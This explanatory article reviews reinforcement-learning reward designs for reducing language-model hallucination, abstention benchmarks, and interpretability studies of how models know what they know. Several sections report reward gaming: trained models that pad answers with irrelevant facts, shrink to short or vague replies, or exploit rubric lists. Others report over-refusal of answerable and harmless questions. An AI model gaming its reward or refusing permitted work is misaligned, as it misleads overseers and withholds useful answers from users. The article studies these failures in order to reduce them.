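In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) instruct the checker to count a factual sentence as unsupported unless it finds a passage that clearly confirms the sentence. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) instead score each sentence of a model's reasoning +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if the evidence does neither.

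| Method | Claim contradicted | Claim not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Reason for Factuality* | Lowers the score | Lowers the score |
| Wang and colleagues | Whole answer fails | Whole answer fails |
| Li and Ng | −1 | 0 |
| *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* | Whole answer fails | No effect |

Suppose a model's biography of Kalai wrongly gives his birthday as 15 June, and none of the retrieved pages mentions his birthday. The model loses points under the first two rules but not under the last. The first two rules would also penalise the true date, so training would teach the model to leave out a fact it knows. Requiring support therefore works best where unverifiable claims are mostly false, while penalising only contradictions gives the least protection on poorly documented subjects. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reduces this problem in training by using only prompts for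 which at least three relevant web pages were found.

### The price of one more claim

The main part of Meta's reward is F/(T + 1), where F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. An answer with three claims, all supported, scores 3/4 = 0.75. An answer with ten claims, eight of them supported, scores 8/11 ≈ 0.73. The longer answer has five more supported claims but scores slightly lower because of its two unsupported ones.

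Suppose the model could add one more claim, which has probability p of being supported. The average score would then be (F + p)/(T + 2), which is an improvement only if

p > F/(T + 1)

The break-even confidence for the next claim is therefore the answer's current score. After three supported claims out of three, the model needs to be more than 75% sure of the fourth, and after 19 out of 19, more than 95% sure of the next. Kang and colleagues' reward of +2 and −3 keeps this threshold at 60% however long the answer is.

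An all-or-nothing reward is even harsher. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of passing the check, an answer with three claims passes 73% of the time and one with ten claims passes 35% of the time. Adding a claim can never raise the chance of passing, so the shortest answer is the safest.

Rewarding the number of supported facts has the opposite weakness. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives a wrong final answer up to one extra point for supported facts in its reasoning, with the maximum reached at 15 facts. It does not penalise unsupported facts in the reasoning, so the reward does not discourage the model from including them.

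Other methods give feedback on separate parts of an answer. Li and Ng reverse the training signal for individual sentences, so training discourages a contradicted sentence even in an answer that scored well overall. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* has the model being trained rate each of its own claims for truth and informativeness.

### Leon Wildes and immigration law

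Answers can also score well by going off topic. In an early experiment, the Meta researchers asked their model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision and plenty of detail, but almost none of it was about Wildes.

The full reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* has three parts:

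reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats the original model's, otherwise 0)

The second part rewards detail, but each additional supported claim adds less than the one before. For the third part, which is meant to penalise irrelevant answers, a language model compares the answer with one from the model before training and picks the better one. λ and μ set the weights of these two parts.

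The researchers started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used 7,000 questions written by another Meta model. They first fine-tuned the model on the most precise of its ten answers to each question, then trained it with GRPO. The table shows averages over six test sets. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Parts of the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
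|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

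The reward for precision alone did not reduce the number of supported claims in this experiment, but it hurt the win rate because some of the facts had little to do with the question. Adding the reward for detail hurt the win rate further, although precision and detail both rose. Only the comparison with the original model's answers brought the win rate above 50%.

Raising λ, the weight on the detail reward, lowers the confidence at which adding a claim breaks even. For an answer with 29 supported claims out of 40, that confidence is about 71% with λ at 0 and 62% with λ at 0.1. In the table, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 while keeping the relevance reward added 15.2 supported claims and 6.2 unsupported ones. About 71% of the extra claims were supported, but the win rate still fell below 50%. The judge seems to have marked answers down more for facts that didn't help the reader than for errors.

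The researchers set λ to zero for their main results, so the model they present as their best was trained without a reward for detail. Its number of supported claims still rose by 23%. DPO on pairs of more and less precise answers reached almost the same precision (67.8%) but a win rate of only 37.8%.

On biographies, the main model's precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1% and its supported claims from 10.3 to 14.8, but more than half of its claims still failed the check. On especially hard questions, supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2, but GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers only 47.1% of the time. Some of the added facts may have been irrelevant, even with a relevance reward.

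No people checked these results because, the researchers say, it would have cost too much, an estimated $4 per answer. The final tests used the original VeriScore with different language models from those used in training. This makes it less likely that the model had merely learned the weaknesses of one checker, but both versions could make the same mistakes.

### One unsupported claim fails the whole answer

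Wang and colleagues, at Peking University and the electronics company Xiaomi, found that answers shrank much more. Their reward for long answers starts at 1 if every claim has support and 0 otherwise. It then subtracts up to 0.2 for formatting errors and up to 0.2 for a lack of detail. An answer that passes therefore earns 1 if it is detailed and 0.8 if it covers only the bare minimum. Cutting details increases the expected reward whenever it raises the chance of passing by more than 20 percentage points. In the earlier example, where each claim is 90% likely to pass, cutting an answer from ten claims to three raises that chance by 38 points.

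The researchers trained Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on a mixture of tasks. For the long-answer questions without a reference text, they took quiz questions that MiMo answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts, and had a language model make them open-ended. The checker could see relevant documents, but the model in training could not. In one version, the checker judged only the final answer, and in the other it also judged the model's written summary of its reasoning.

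The tests included biographies and LongFact, a set of questions that call for detailed answers. The number of true claims is the total number of claims multiplied by the share that were accurate.

| Model and training | Claims per biography | Accurate claims in biographies | True claims per biography | True claims per LongFact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 16.6 | 28.7% | 4.8 | 20.3 |
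| Qwen3-4B, final answer judged | 5.2 | 52.2% | 2.7 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, summary judged too | 8.0 | 75.7% | 6.1 | 14.3 |
| MiMo-7B, before | 19.7 | 19.1% | 3.8 | 19.7 |
| MiMo-7B, final answer judged | 9.6 | 32.7% | 3.1 | 14.4 |
| MiMo-7B, summary judged too | 11.3 | 27.2% | 3.1 | 14.5 |

In Qwen's biographies, training on the final answer alone removed about nine false claims and two true ones. On LongFact, where about 90% of the original model's claims were already accurate, it removed about two false claims and more than nine true ones. The same caution can therefore be worthwhile when a model writes about obscure people but not when it writes about subjects it knows well. The version with summaries increased the number of true claims in Qwen's biographies, but not in MiMo's or on LongFact, so it isn't a reliable way to avoid losing true claims.

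Wang and colleagues also report the share of answers in which every claim is accurate. For Qwen's biographies, it rose from 5% to about 44%. However, an answer with no claims counts as fully accurate, and in a human check the trained Qwen models declined about 30% of these questions, so refusals may make up about two thirds of the 44%. Refusals also lower the average number of claims, which was 5.2 across all replies. If 30% of the replies contained no claims, the remaining biographies averaged about seven.

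### Caution first, accuracy later

For short questions, the same training gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering is the better choice only when the chance of being right is above 10%. The original Qwen model was right on less than 4% of the SimpleQA questions it attempted, so on average it did better to decline. When the checker judged only the final answer, Qwen's wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 70.6% to 5.0%, and its correct answers fell from 2.7% to 0.7%. The version with summaries ended with 13.0% wrong and 1.8% correct. When only the final answer was judged, MiMo's wrong answers fell from 51.1% to 12.4%, while its correct answers stayed at 1.9%.

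The models did better on TriviaQA's easier quiz questions, which were also part of the training. Qwen's correct answers rose from 33.7% to 41.2%, and its wrong ones fell from 65.9% to 18.8%. MiMo's wrong answers fell steeply during the first 40 steps of training, while its correct answers barely increased. Its accuracy began to climb only after its error rate had levelled off. Bottman and Oblomkov describe the same race, and here the model went on to answer more questions correctly.

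In a separate experiment, the model's habit of declining depended on an instruction in the prompt. Only half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the test prompts left this instruction out, the model no longer declined any of the unanswerable questions. The mixed prompts may have taught it to decline only when it saw the instruction. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt, the text that precedes each conversation.

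### Rewarding what an answer covers

Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to prevent short answers. One gave a reward when a judge found the new answer more informative than the original model's. It barely increased the number of claims, perhaps because the original answers contained so many errors that the judge preferred shorter ones. The other, which compared the number of claims with the number in the original model's answer, produced longer answers but the lowest accuracy on all three long-answer tests.

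Rewarding an answer for its number of claims also rewards invented claims. In the Baidu study *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues instead reward an answer for covering a checklist of facts. To build the checklist, they ask the pretrained model each question eight times and keep the important claims that Wikipedia supports, so it contains only facts the model has already stated. A second reward model scores the truth of each claim in the answer. Like Kang and colleagues' conservative reward model, it learns from labelled claims that the pretrained model made.

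The table shows how Qwen2.5-14B's results changed with the weights of these rewards. Recall compares the number of supported claims with a target of 32. The win rate is against the pretrained model, a weak baseline.

| Reward | Precision, encyclopedic questions | Recall, encyclopedic questions | Win rate, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 43.5% | 66.1% | – |
| Truth only | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |
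| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
| Half truth, half checklist | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |

Rewarding truth alone produced the most precise answers but cut recall by almost half. Adding the checklist restored recall but lost more than half of the gain in precision. Preparing the checklists took time, but training was then faster because it no longer required searches. Scoring an answer took about 2 seconds, compared with 11 for VeriScore, when both ran their steps in parallel.

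In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a list of required and optional points for each question. Unlike a checklist of known facts, this list indicates which facts a reader needs. The paper reports the same trade-off, in which a strict reward for support reduces coverage and a reward for the listed points alone weakens support.

Models can also exploit such lists. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training in which answers covered more of the listed points but became less precise, relevant or concise. The trained model won when strong judges scored answers against the list, but lost when similar judges compared the answers without it. So a better checker can't fully solve the problem if the list leaves out something that matters.

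### Keeping the odds among error-free answers

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, presented at ICML in 2026, uses a Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR), which is 1 if the checker finds no contradiction in the answer and 0 if it finds any. The method does not reward detail. A KL penalty is meant to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour.

To see why this could work, let a(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y, let r(y) be the reward, and let β be the strength of the KL penalty. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives the best possible trained model for this kind of reward. For any distribution of answers q,

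average reward − β KL(q‖a) = β log Z − β KL(q‖p)

where p(y) = a(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The term β log Z doesn't depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is q = p. This multiplies the original probability of every error-free answer by the same factor, exp(1/β)/Z. For two such answers,

p(y₁)/p(y₂) = a(y₁)/a(y₂)

Suppose the original model answers a question with a detailed, error-free reply 10% of the time, a short, error-free reply 5% of the time and "I don't know" 5% of the time. The other 80% of its replies contain errors. As β approaches zero, the replies with errors disappear and the other three rise to 50%, 25% and 25%. The detailed reply is still twice as likely as the short one.

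Answers can become shorter on average even if short and long error-free answers earn the same reward. Suppose a model writes three-claim and ten-claim answers equally often, and each claim has an independent 90% chance of being right. If training removes every answer with an error, 68% of the remaining answers are short, because the long ones were more likely to contain an error.

The KL penalty also keeps the model from declining every request. Declining earns 1, the same as a correct answer, so answering breaks even only at 100% confidence. Suppose a model responds "I don't know" to 2% of requests for Kalai's birthday and otherwise gives a random date. If a retrieved page gives his birthday, the ideal trained model would respond "I don't know" 88% of the time and give the right date 12% of the time. For a person outside the training data, the model has no information about which date would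 pass the check, so only the tendency to decline can carry over.

### When the penalty is too weak

The formula describes a model that can take on any distribution of answers, which a real network can't do. Dymetman argues that a very small β may therefore push a real network towards a few safe answers. In one example, two imperfect models have five possible outputs, three of them valid. One model stays close to the ideal distribution and gives valid outputs 93% of the time, while the other puts most of its probability on one output and reaches 98%. With a small enough β, the second model scores higher.

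When unsupported claims are penalised, a model can lower its risk by giving short, vague replies to questions that call for long answers. This happened in a Binary RAR experiment that varied β, the weight of the KL penalty. With β at 0.001, a model gave very brief, uninformative answers and did worse on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. With β at 0.003, this did not happen. The main experiments used 0.003 for Qwen3-4B but 0.001 for Qwen3-8B, so the safe value may depend on the model. The experiment shows that models can cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers if the KL penalty is too weak, although a summary of the paper for general readers claims they can't. Wang and colleagues used no KL penalty, which may partly explain why their models' answers became so short.

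### Fewer false claims, almost as many true ones

The table shows the main results for Qwen3-8B. In long answers, a hallucination is a claim that a later check does not find to be supported, and in short answers it is a wrong answer. The last column is an average over ten tests, including instruction following, maths and code.

| Training | Hallucinations, long answers | Hallucinations, short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten tests |
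|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO on factuality | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| GRPO, general quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Training for general quality made hallucinations in long answers more common. Training with Binary RAR reduced them slightly more than training with VeriScore did. Binary RAR also had little effect on AlpacaEval performance, while VeriScore lowered it substantially. On biographies, Binary RAR cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6. Nearly all the dropped claims were unsupported, as the average number of true claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

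The reward had allowed claims that the retrieved text didn't mention, but the final test counted them as hallucinations. The large drop suggests that the model became more careful about unverifiable claims too. This makes sense if the model can't predict which of its invented details a web page will contradict.

For short answers, the model learned to decline questions when it was allowed to say "I don't know". It declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, which covers subjects of varying popularity, and 27.5% of those in the science test GPQA. Correct answers fell from about 20% to 18% on PopQA and from about 49% to 44% on GPQA. Only about 5% of the answers it newly withheld on PopQA would have been correct, compared with about 17% on GPQA. When the prompt told the model to answer every question, it was as accurate as before training, so the training had not erased the facts.

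The researchers also tried three other rewards, each of which preserved general helpfulness less well: a pass/fail reward with a VeriScore threshold of 0.5, the share of claims without contradictions, and the checker's rating of the whole answer from 0 to 10. When the reward was the share of uncontradicted claims, for instance, the model added true but less relevant statements.

The evidence that Binary RAR preserves other skills is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers stopped training if the score on any of the ten tests fell by more than 10%, so they used the same tests to help choose the model and to evaluate it. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, hallucinations in long answers fell from 66.2% to 37.7%, and the average test score fell from 58.7 to 58.2. The comparison with VeriScore seems to have used the share of supported claims as the only reward, without the relevance check that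 Meta found necessary, so it doesn't show whether Binary RAR would beat Meta's best version.

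## Do cautious models know what they do not know, or only refuse more?

Most of these methods lower the hallucination rate partly by making models decline more often. A lower rate therefore doesn't show that a model can tell what it knows from what it doesn't. A model that declined half of all questions at random would also make about half as many errors.

### Two models with the same error rate

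Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right and 60 wrong. One kind of training produces model A, which declines half the questions at random. Another produces model B, which declines mainly the questions it used to get wrong.

| | Before training | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 20 | 36 |
| Wrong | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Declined | 0 | 50 | 34 |
| Formerly correct answers now declined | – | 50% | 10% |
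| Formerly wrong answers now declined | – | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy among questions answered | 40% | 40% | 55% |

Both models hallucinate on 30% of the questions, but A has lost 20 correct answers and B only four. Of the questions a model used to answer correctly, the share it now declines measures over-refusal. Of the questions it used to answer wrongly, the share it now declines measures how well it holds back when it lacks knowledge. In A the two shares are equal, so its refusals don't depend on whether it knows the answer.

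The two models also differ in accuracy on the questions they answered, but a model could score 100% on this measure by answering one easy question correctly and refusing the rest. By this measure, R-Tuning made Qwen somewhat selective, even though the model refused many questions it could have answered.

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, turned the two shares into scores. Their prudence score covers the questions that the model failed to answer correctly both before and after training, and gives the share of these that it now declines. Their over-conservativeness score covers the questions that it answered correctly before training, and gives the share that it now declines. They combine the two:

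honesty score = ½ × (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness)

A model that declines a share d of all questions at random has a prudence of d and an over-conservativeness of d. Its honesty score is ½ × (d + 1 − d), or 50%, whether it declines none, some or all of them. Only selective refusals can therefore raise the score above 50%. Model A scores 50% and model B 70%.

Yang and colleagues asked Llama 2 13B Chat each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions ten times, then fine-tuned it on those questions. The table compares three ways of labelling the data against a prompt that simply allows the model to decline.

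| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 73.7% |
| Prompt only | 33.8% | 12.5% | 60.6% | 64.7% |
| Refusal if all ten attempts were wrong | 47.7% | 9.9% | 68.9% | 71.3% |
| The same, with confidence in words before each answer | 58.9% | 10.7% | 74.1% | 73.3% |
| All ten attempts used, with each wrong one replaced by a refusal | 67.7% | 15.9% | 75.9% | 68.9% |

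All the trained models were clearly selective. The last model has the highest honesty score, but this depends on weighting prudence and over-conservativeness equally. The original model knew almost three quarters of the answers, so a point of over-conservativeness affects more questions than a point of prudence. Per 100 questions, the last model avoided roughly two more errors than the model that states its confidence, but declined about four more questions that the original model had answered correctly.

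The selectivity also carried over to new questions, though less well. On a set of clear questions that people had typed into Google, the last model declined 64.7% of those it couldn't answer and 24.4% of those the original model had answered correctly. It did much better on two sets that Yang and colleagues built, declining 86.2% of questions about scientific papers from 2023 and 9.4% of questions that the model had written and could almost certainly answer. These two sets are easier to tell apart because a model could simply decline every question that appears to be about a recent paper.

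Over-conservativeness only approximates over-refusal. It counts a lucky guess by the original model as knowledge, so it penalizes a model that rightly declines the same question. It also leaves out questions that the original model got wrong but could have learned to answer with different training.

### When the question is the problem

Some questions, unlike the one about Kalai's birthday, have no good direct answer for anyone. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much of a steroid to give when the vet has prescribed 5 mg/kg. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned.

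AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly, along with ordinary ones that it should. The questions fall into six overlapping kinds:

- answer unknown: nobody has established an answer
- false premise: the question assumes something untrue
- stale: the answer may have changed since the model's training
- subjective: the answer depends on personal views
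- underspecified context: a necessary fact is missing, such as the dog's weight
- underspecified intent: it isn't clear what the user is asking

The benchmark defines abstention broadly, so a request for more information, a partial answer or an answer with caveats can count. A language model judges the replies, and its verdicts matched human labels 88% of the time.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that the leading models of the time handled one set of questions with unknown answers almost perfectly, but almost never abstained on a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones, even when the researchers compared Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

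Training two chat models to reason at length made them abstain 24% less on average, even in maths and science, the subjects that the training had emphasised. When a problem lacked necessary information, the reasoning models often invented it and then solved the problem. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions but did not make it abstain more often.

The training stages of Tülu 3, an open family of models, suggest one cause. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly increased abstention, while the final stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, reduced it. This agrees with what Song and colleagues found when they trained models on maths with right-or-wrong rewards.

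The reasoning models sometimes detected the problem, since their written reasoning expressed doubt more often than their final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models detect internally that a problem can't be solved but don't state this in their answers. If that is right, part of the remedy is to make models' answers reflect what they already detect. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, a system prompt describing when to abstain helped without causing many unnecessary refusals.

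In 2026, Pan and colleagues tested three leading models from late 2025 on one dataset of each kind. Each cell gives the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, then the share of its abstentions that were justified.

| Kind of question | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 100% / 89% | 96% / 92% | 83% / 86% |
| Underspecified intent | 100% / 79% | 84% / 88% | 96% / 98% |
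| Stale | 73% / 77% | 36% / 77% | 20% / 100% |
| Underspecified context (maths) | 62% / 100% | 68% / 100% | 62% / 100% |
| False premise | 56% / 83% | 59% / 74% | 67% / 88% |
| Subjective | 86% / 100% | 93% / 93% | 100% / 100% |

All three models still answered about a third of the maths problems that lacked necessary information, and at least a third of the questions with false premises. Most of their abstentions were justified, so answering too readily was a bigger problem on this benchmark than refusing too often. Model size seems to matter little, since Pan and colleagues' own 8-billion-parameter model had a higher F1 score than all three on unknown-answer questions and came within ten points of the best on every other kind.

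These figures are rough, because the percentages are consistent with samples of only about 14 to 56 unanswerable questions per dataset. The low scores on stale questions may also be partly an artefact, since newer models could have learned some of the changed answers and the paper doesn't mention updating the labels. Pan and colleagues attribute Gemini's 50% accuracy on the subjective set to severe over-abstention, but they also report that all of its abstentions were justified, which contradicts that explanation.

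### A signal for familiar names

A model can decline questions selectively only if something inside it distinguishes what it knows from what it doesn't. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

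They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal state down into a small number of active features taken from a large catalogue. For each feature, they calculated

separation score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

They reversed the subtraction to find features that detect unknown names. To avoid features specific to one type of name, they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types and picked the highest-ranked ones. One of these features responds to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The feature for unknown names was also more active on songs released after the models were trained.

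To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers strengthened them while the chat version of the model was answering. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and even a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent facts about "Wilson Brown", a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

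Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the pretrained model, before any refusal training. Fine-tuning therefore seems to connect "I don't know" to a signal the model already had. This is good evidence that a trained model can do more than refuse at random, and it helps explain why Kang and colleagues' refusal labels worked only when they matched what the model knew.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines by default because a group of features, active for any question, pushes it to respond that it has too little information. When a question is about someone familiar, such as Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress this default and the model answers. For an unknown name, "Michael Batkin", the default stays active and the model declines. When the researchers artificially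 activated the "known answer" features, Claude fairly consistently answered that Batkin plays chess.

The mechanism can also fail without any interference. If Claude recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person, recognising it may be enough to switch off the default refusal. The model then makes up an answer. A blog review of Anthropic's full paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gives the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's name as one that could have this effect.

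A question about Kalai's birthday could cause the same problem. Kalai has published many papers, so a model may recognize his name without having learned his birthday. A signal that responds to the name would then make the model more likely to give a date, even though it can't give the right one. This might explain DeepSeek-V3's three wrong dates, but the published example includes no analysis of the model's internals.

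A model can also be familiar with a subject but have learned something false about it. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the model confidently placing the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic. Strengthening or weakening the entity features affected this wrong answer too. A model that relies on familiarity will therefore tend to make confident errors about well-known subjects, like those Cheang and colleagues found.

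Neither study fully explains what makes a model decline to answer. Anthropic notes that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts. Ferrando and colleagues warn that the signal may apply only to recalling facts about named things, not to other kinds of self-knowledge.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety

Kim and Kumar (2026) point out in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that safety training often makes chatbots refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. These refusals involve internal changes similar to those behind "I don't know", so training one kind of refusal could affect the other.

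Son and colleagues found this similarity using 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set has one question about something fictional or unverifiable, one request for something unsafe or private, and a close rewording of each that the model should answer. Subtracting the model's internal state for an answerable prompt from its state for the refused counterpart isolates the change that goes with refusing.

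The changes for the two kinds of refusal were not interchangeable, however. A simple classifier trained on the internal states to separate unsafe requests from their harmless counterparts also separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones, with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on unanswerable questions was only 58% to 63% accurate on unsafe requests, where guessing would give 50%. The two kinds of refusal differed most clearly in the last layers, where refusals of unanswerable questions became associated with words about availability, and refusals of unsafe requests with words about law and privacy. Son and colleagues conclude that a model selects refusal first and the reason for it later.

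The overlap may be smaller for everyday factual questions. All the prompts came from 20 mostly sensitive categories, such as personal data and fraud. A model may refuse to give a fictional person's phone number because of privacy concerns as well as a lack of knowledge, but privacy would not be a reason to refuse a question about a song's release date.

Son and colleagues found that training models only on knowledge refusals or only on safety also changed how often they refused in the other area. After training only on knowledge refusals, Llama's refusals of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous rose from 26% to 60%, and Qwen's rose from 35% to 55%, but Gemma's fell from 83% to 69%. After training only on safety, all three models refused more TriviaQA questions and answered fewer correctly. Gemma changed the most, with refusals rising from 12% to 42% and correct answers falling from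 68% to 45%.

When the researchers combined the two, the order of training affected both safety refusals and general ability. Each table cell gives the MMLU score, the GSM8K score and the share of harmless prompts refused.

| Model | Original | Knowledge first, then safety | Safety first, then knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 63% / 66% / 26% | 62% / 67% / 15% | 47% / 35% / 75% |
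| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69% / 63% / 35% | 70% / 70% / 18% | 61% / 60% / 66% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 71% / 48% / 83% | 70% / 52% / 32% | 60% / 45% / 84% |

Training on knowledge before safety reduced unnecessary safety refusals in all three models, while the reverse order increased them, though only slightly in Gemma. This may be because the safety training taught the models to answer harmless requests that look risky, so it could undo some of the earlier stage's excess refusals when it came last. The knowledge training had no such examples. The better order might change with different safety data.

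Spillover also means that if a developer weakens a model's shared tendency to refuse so that it stops rejecting harmless requests, the model may start hallucinating again on questions it should decline. Llama's results fit this. Adding safety training after knowledge training raised its correct answers on Natural Questions from 18% to 24%, but also raised its wrong answers from 21% to 35%. Wrong answers did not rise in Qwen or Gemma, so the side effect is not certain, but it is worth testing for.

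### A hedged guess or no answer?

None of these measures shows whether people are better off when a model declines to answer. Yang and colleagues argue that users can trust a model more if it says when it doesn't know something. They checked helpfulness only with AI judges, on tasks such as summaries and creative writing. The average rating from GPT-4, one of the judges, hardly changed, from 8.62 out of 10 before training to 8.61 and 8.56 for two of the trained models. This suggests that refusal training left the models' general writing intact, but the ratings don't measure how people react to "I don't know".

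The argument for a hedged guess is that it gives the user information that a refusal would not. If a model has narrowed Kalai's birthday down to two dates, naming both lets the user check them. Pan and colleagues warn that an unnecessary refusal could withhold life-saving knowledge in medicine. They also note that in real conversations a model can give a partial answer or ask a clarifying question. Yang and colleagues' results give this view some support, since the model that stated its confidence in words kept almost all of its original accuracy.

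The case for refusing is that hedging helps only when models hedge on the answers that need it, and current models do this poorly. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, gave five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version without its main subject. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined on only about a third of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest, and 52% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the complete questions.

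Their wording was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. Three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, but unhedged ones were still wrong 40% of the time. Given one right and one wrong answer, a reader judging by the wording alone would pick out the wrong one only 56% of the time, counting ties as half correct. Sadi and colleagues cite earlier research showing that users rely on whatever confidence an answer expresses, so users are likely to believe a wrong answer that has no hedge.

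The models added these hedges unprompted, and the instruction to answer accurately and concisely may have discouraged hedging. Training can make expressed confidence more informative, as Damani and colleagues' method did. A hedged guess is therefore probably better than a refusal when the model has real partial knowledge, its stated confidence is reliable and the user can check the answer. "I don't know" is more informative than a hedged guess when the model is picking a date from the whole calendar.

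## What do the models in public use show?

Most of the training experiments described so far used open models much smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Less is known about how the large companies train their models. They often publish hallucination scores for a new model, but rarely the rewards used to train it.

### What developers disclose

According to the system card for GPT-5, the safety report OpenAI released with the model in August 2025, OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, for instance because OpenAI had disabled a web-browsing tool the task required, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. OpenAI did not publish the size of this reward for declining, so nobody outside the company can calculate the break-even confidence.

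Other disclosures are less specific. Meta described using probing to write refusal examples for Llama 3's supervised training. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* mentions "anti-hallucination training" without explaining it. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Google announced in November 2026 that Gemini 4 Neon had the company's lowest hallucination rate so far in internal tests with its coding tool, Antigravity. The report doesn't describe the training method.

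### Questions about missing charts

OpenAI deleted the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, to test how its models respond when part of a question is missing. According to GPT-5's launch announcement, the earlier model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

A model can detect a missing chart by checking the prompt, but a question about Kalai's birthday doesn't show whether the model has stored the date. GPT-5 did much worse on questions of this second kind. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested it on difficult factual questions. When GPT-5 didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 81% of the time, rather than declining or giving a partly correct one. Training on impossible tasks may therefore teach a model to notice that something is missing from the prompt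 without teaching it much about the limits of its memory. Song and colleagues' training on unanswerable maths problems left the same possibility open.

### Three scores from one test

Jackson and colleagues work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers. Their benchmark, AA-Omniscience, began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those too easy for leading models.

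The models answer from memory, without searching the web. The prompt tells them to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than a wrong answer. Another language model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the energy content of coal coke, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct because it lacks the requested decimal place, and "28.0" is incorrect.

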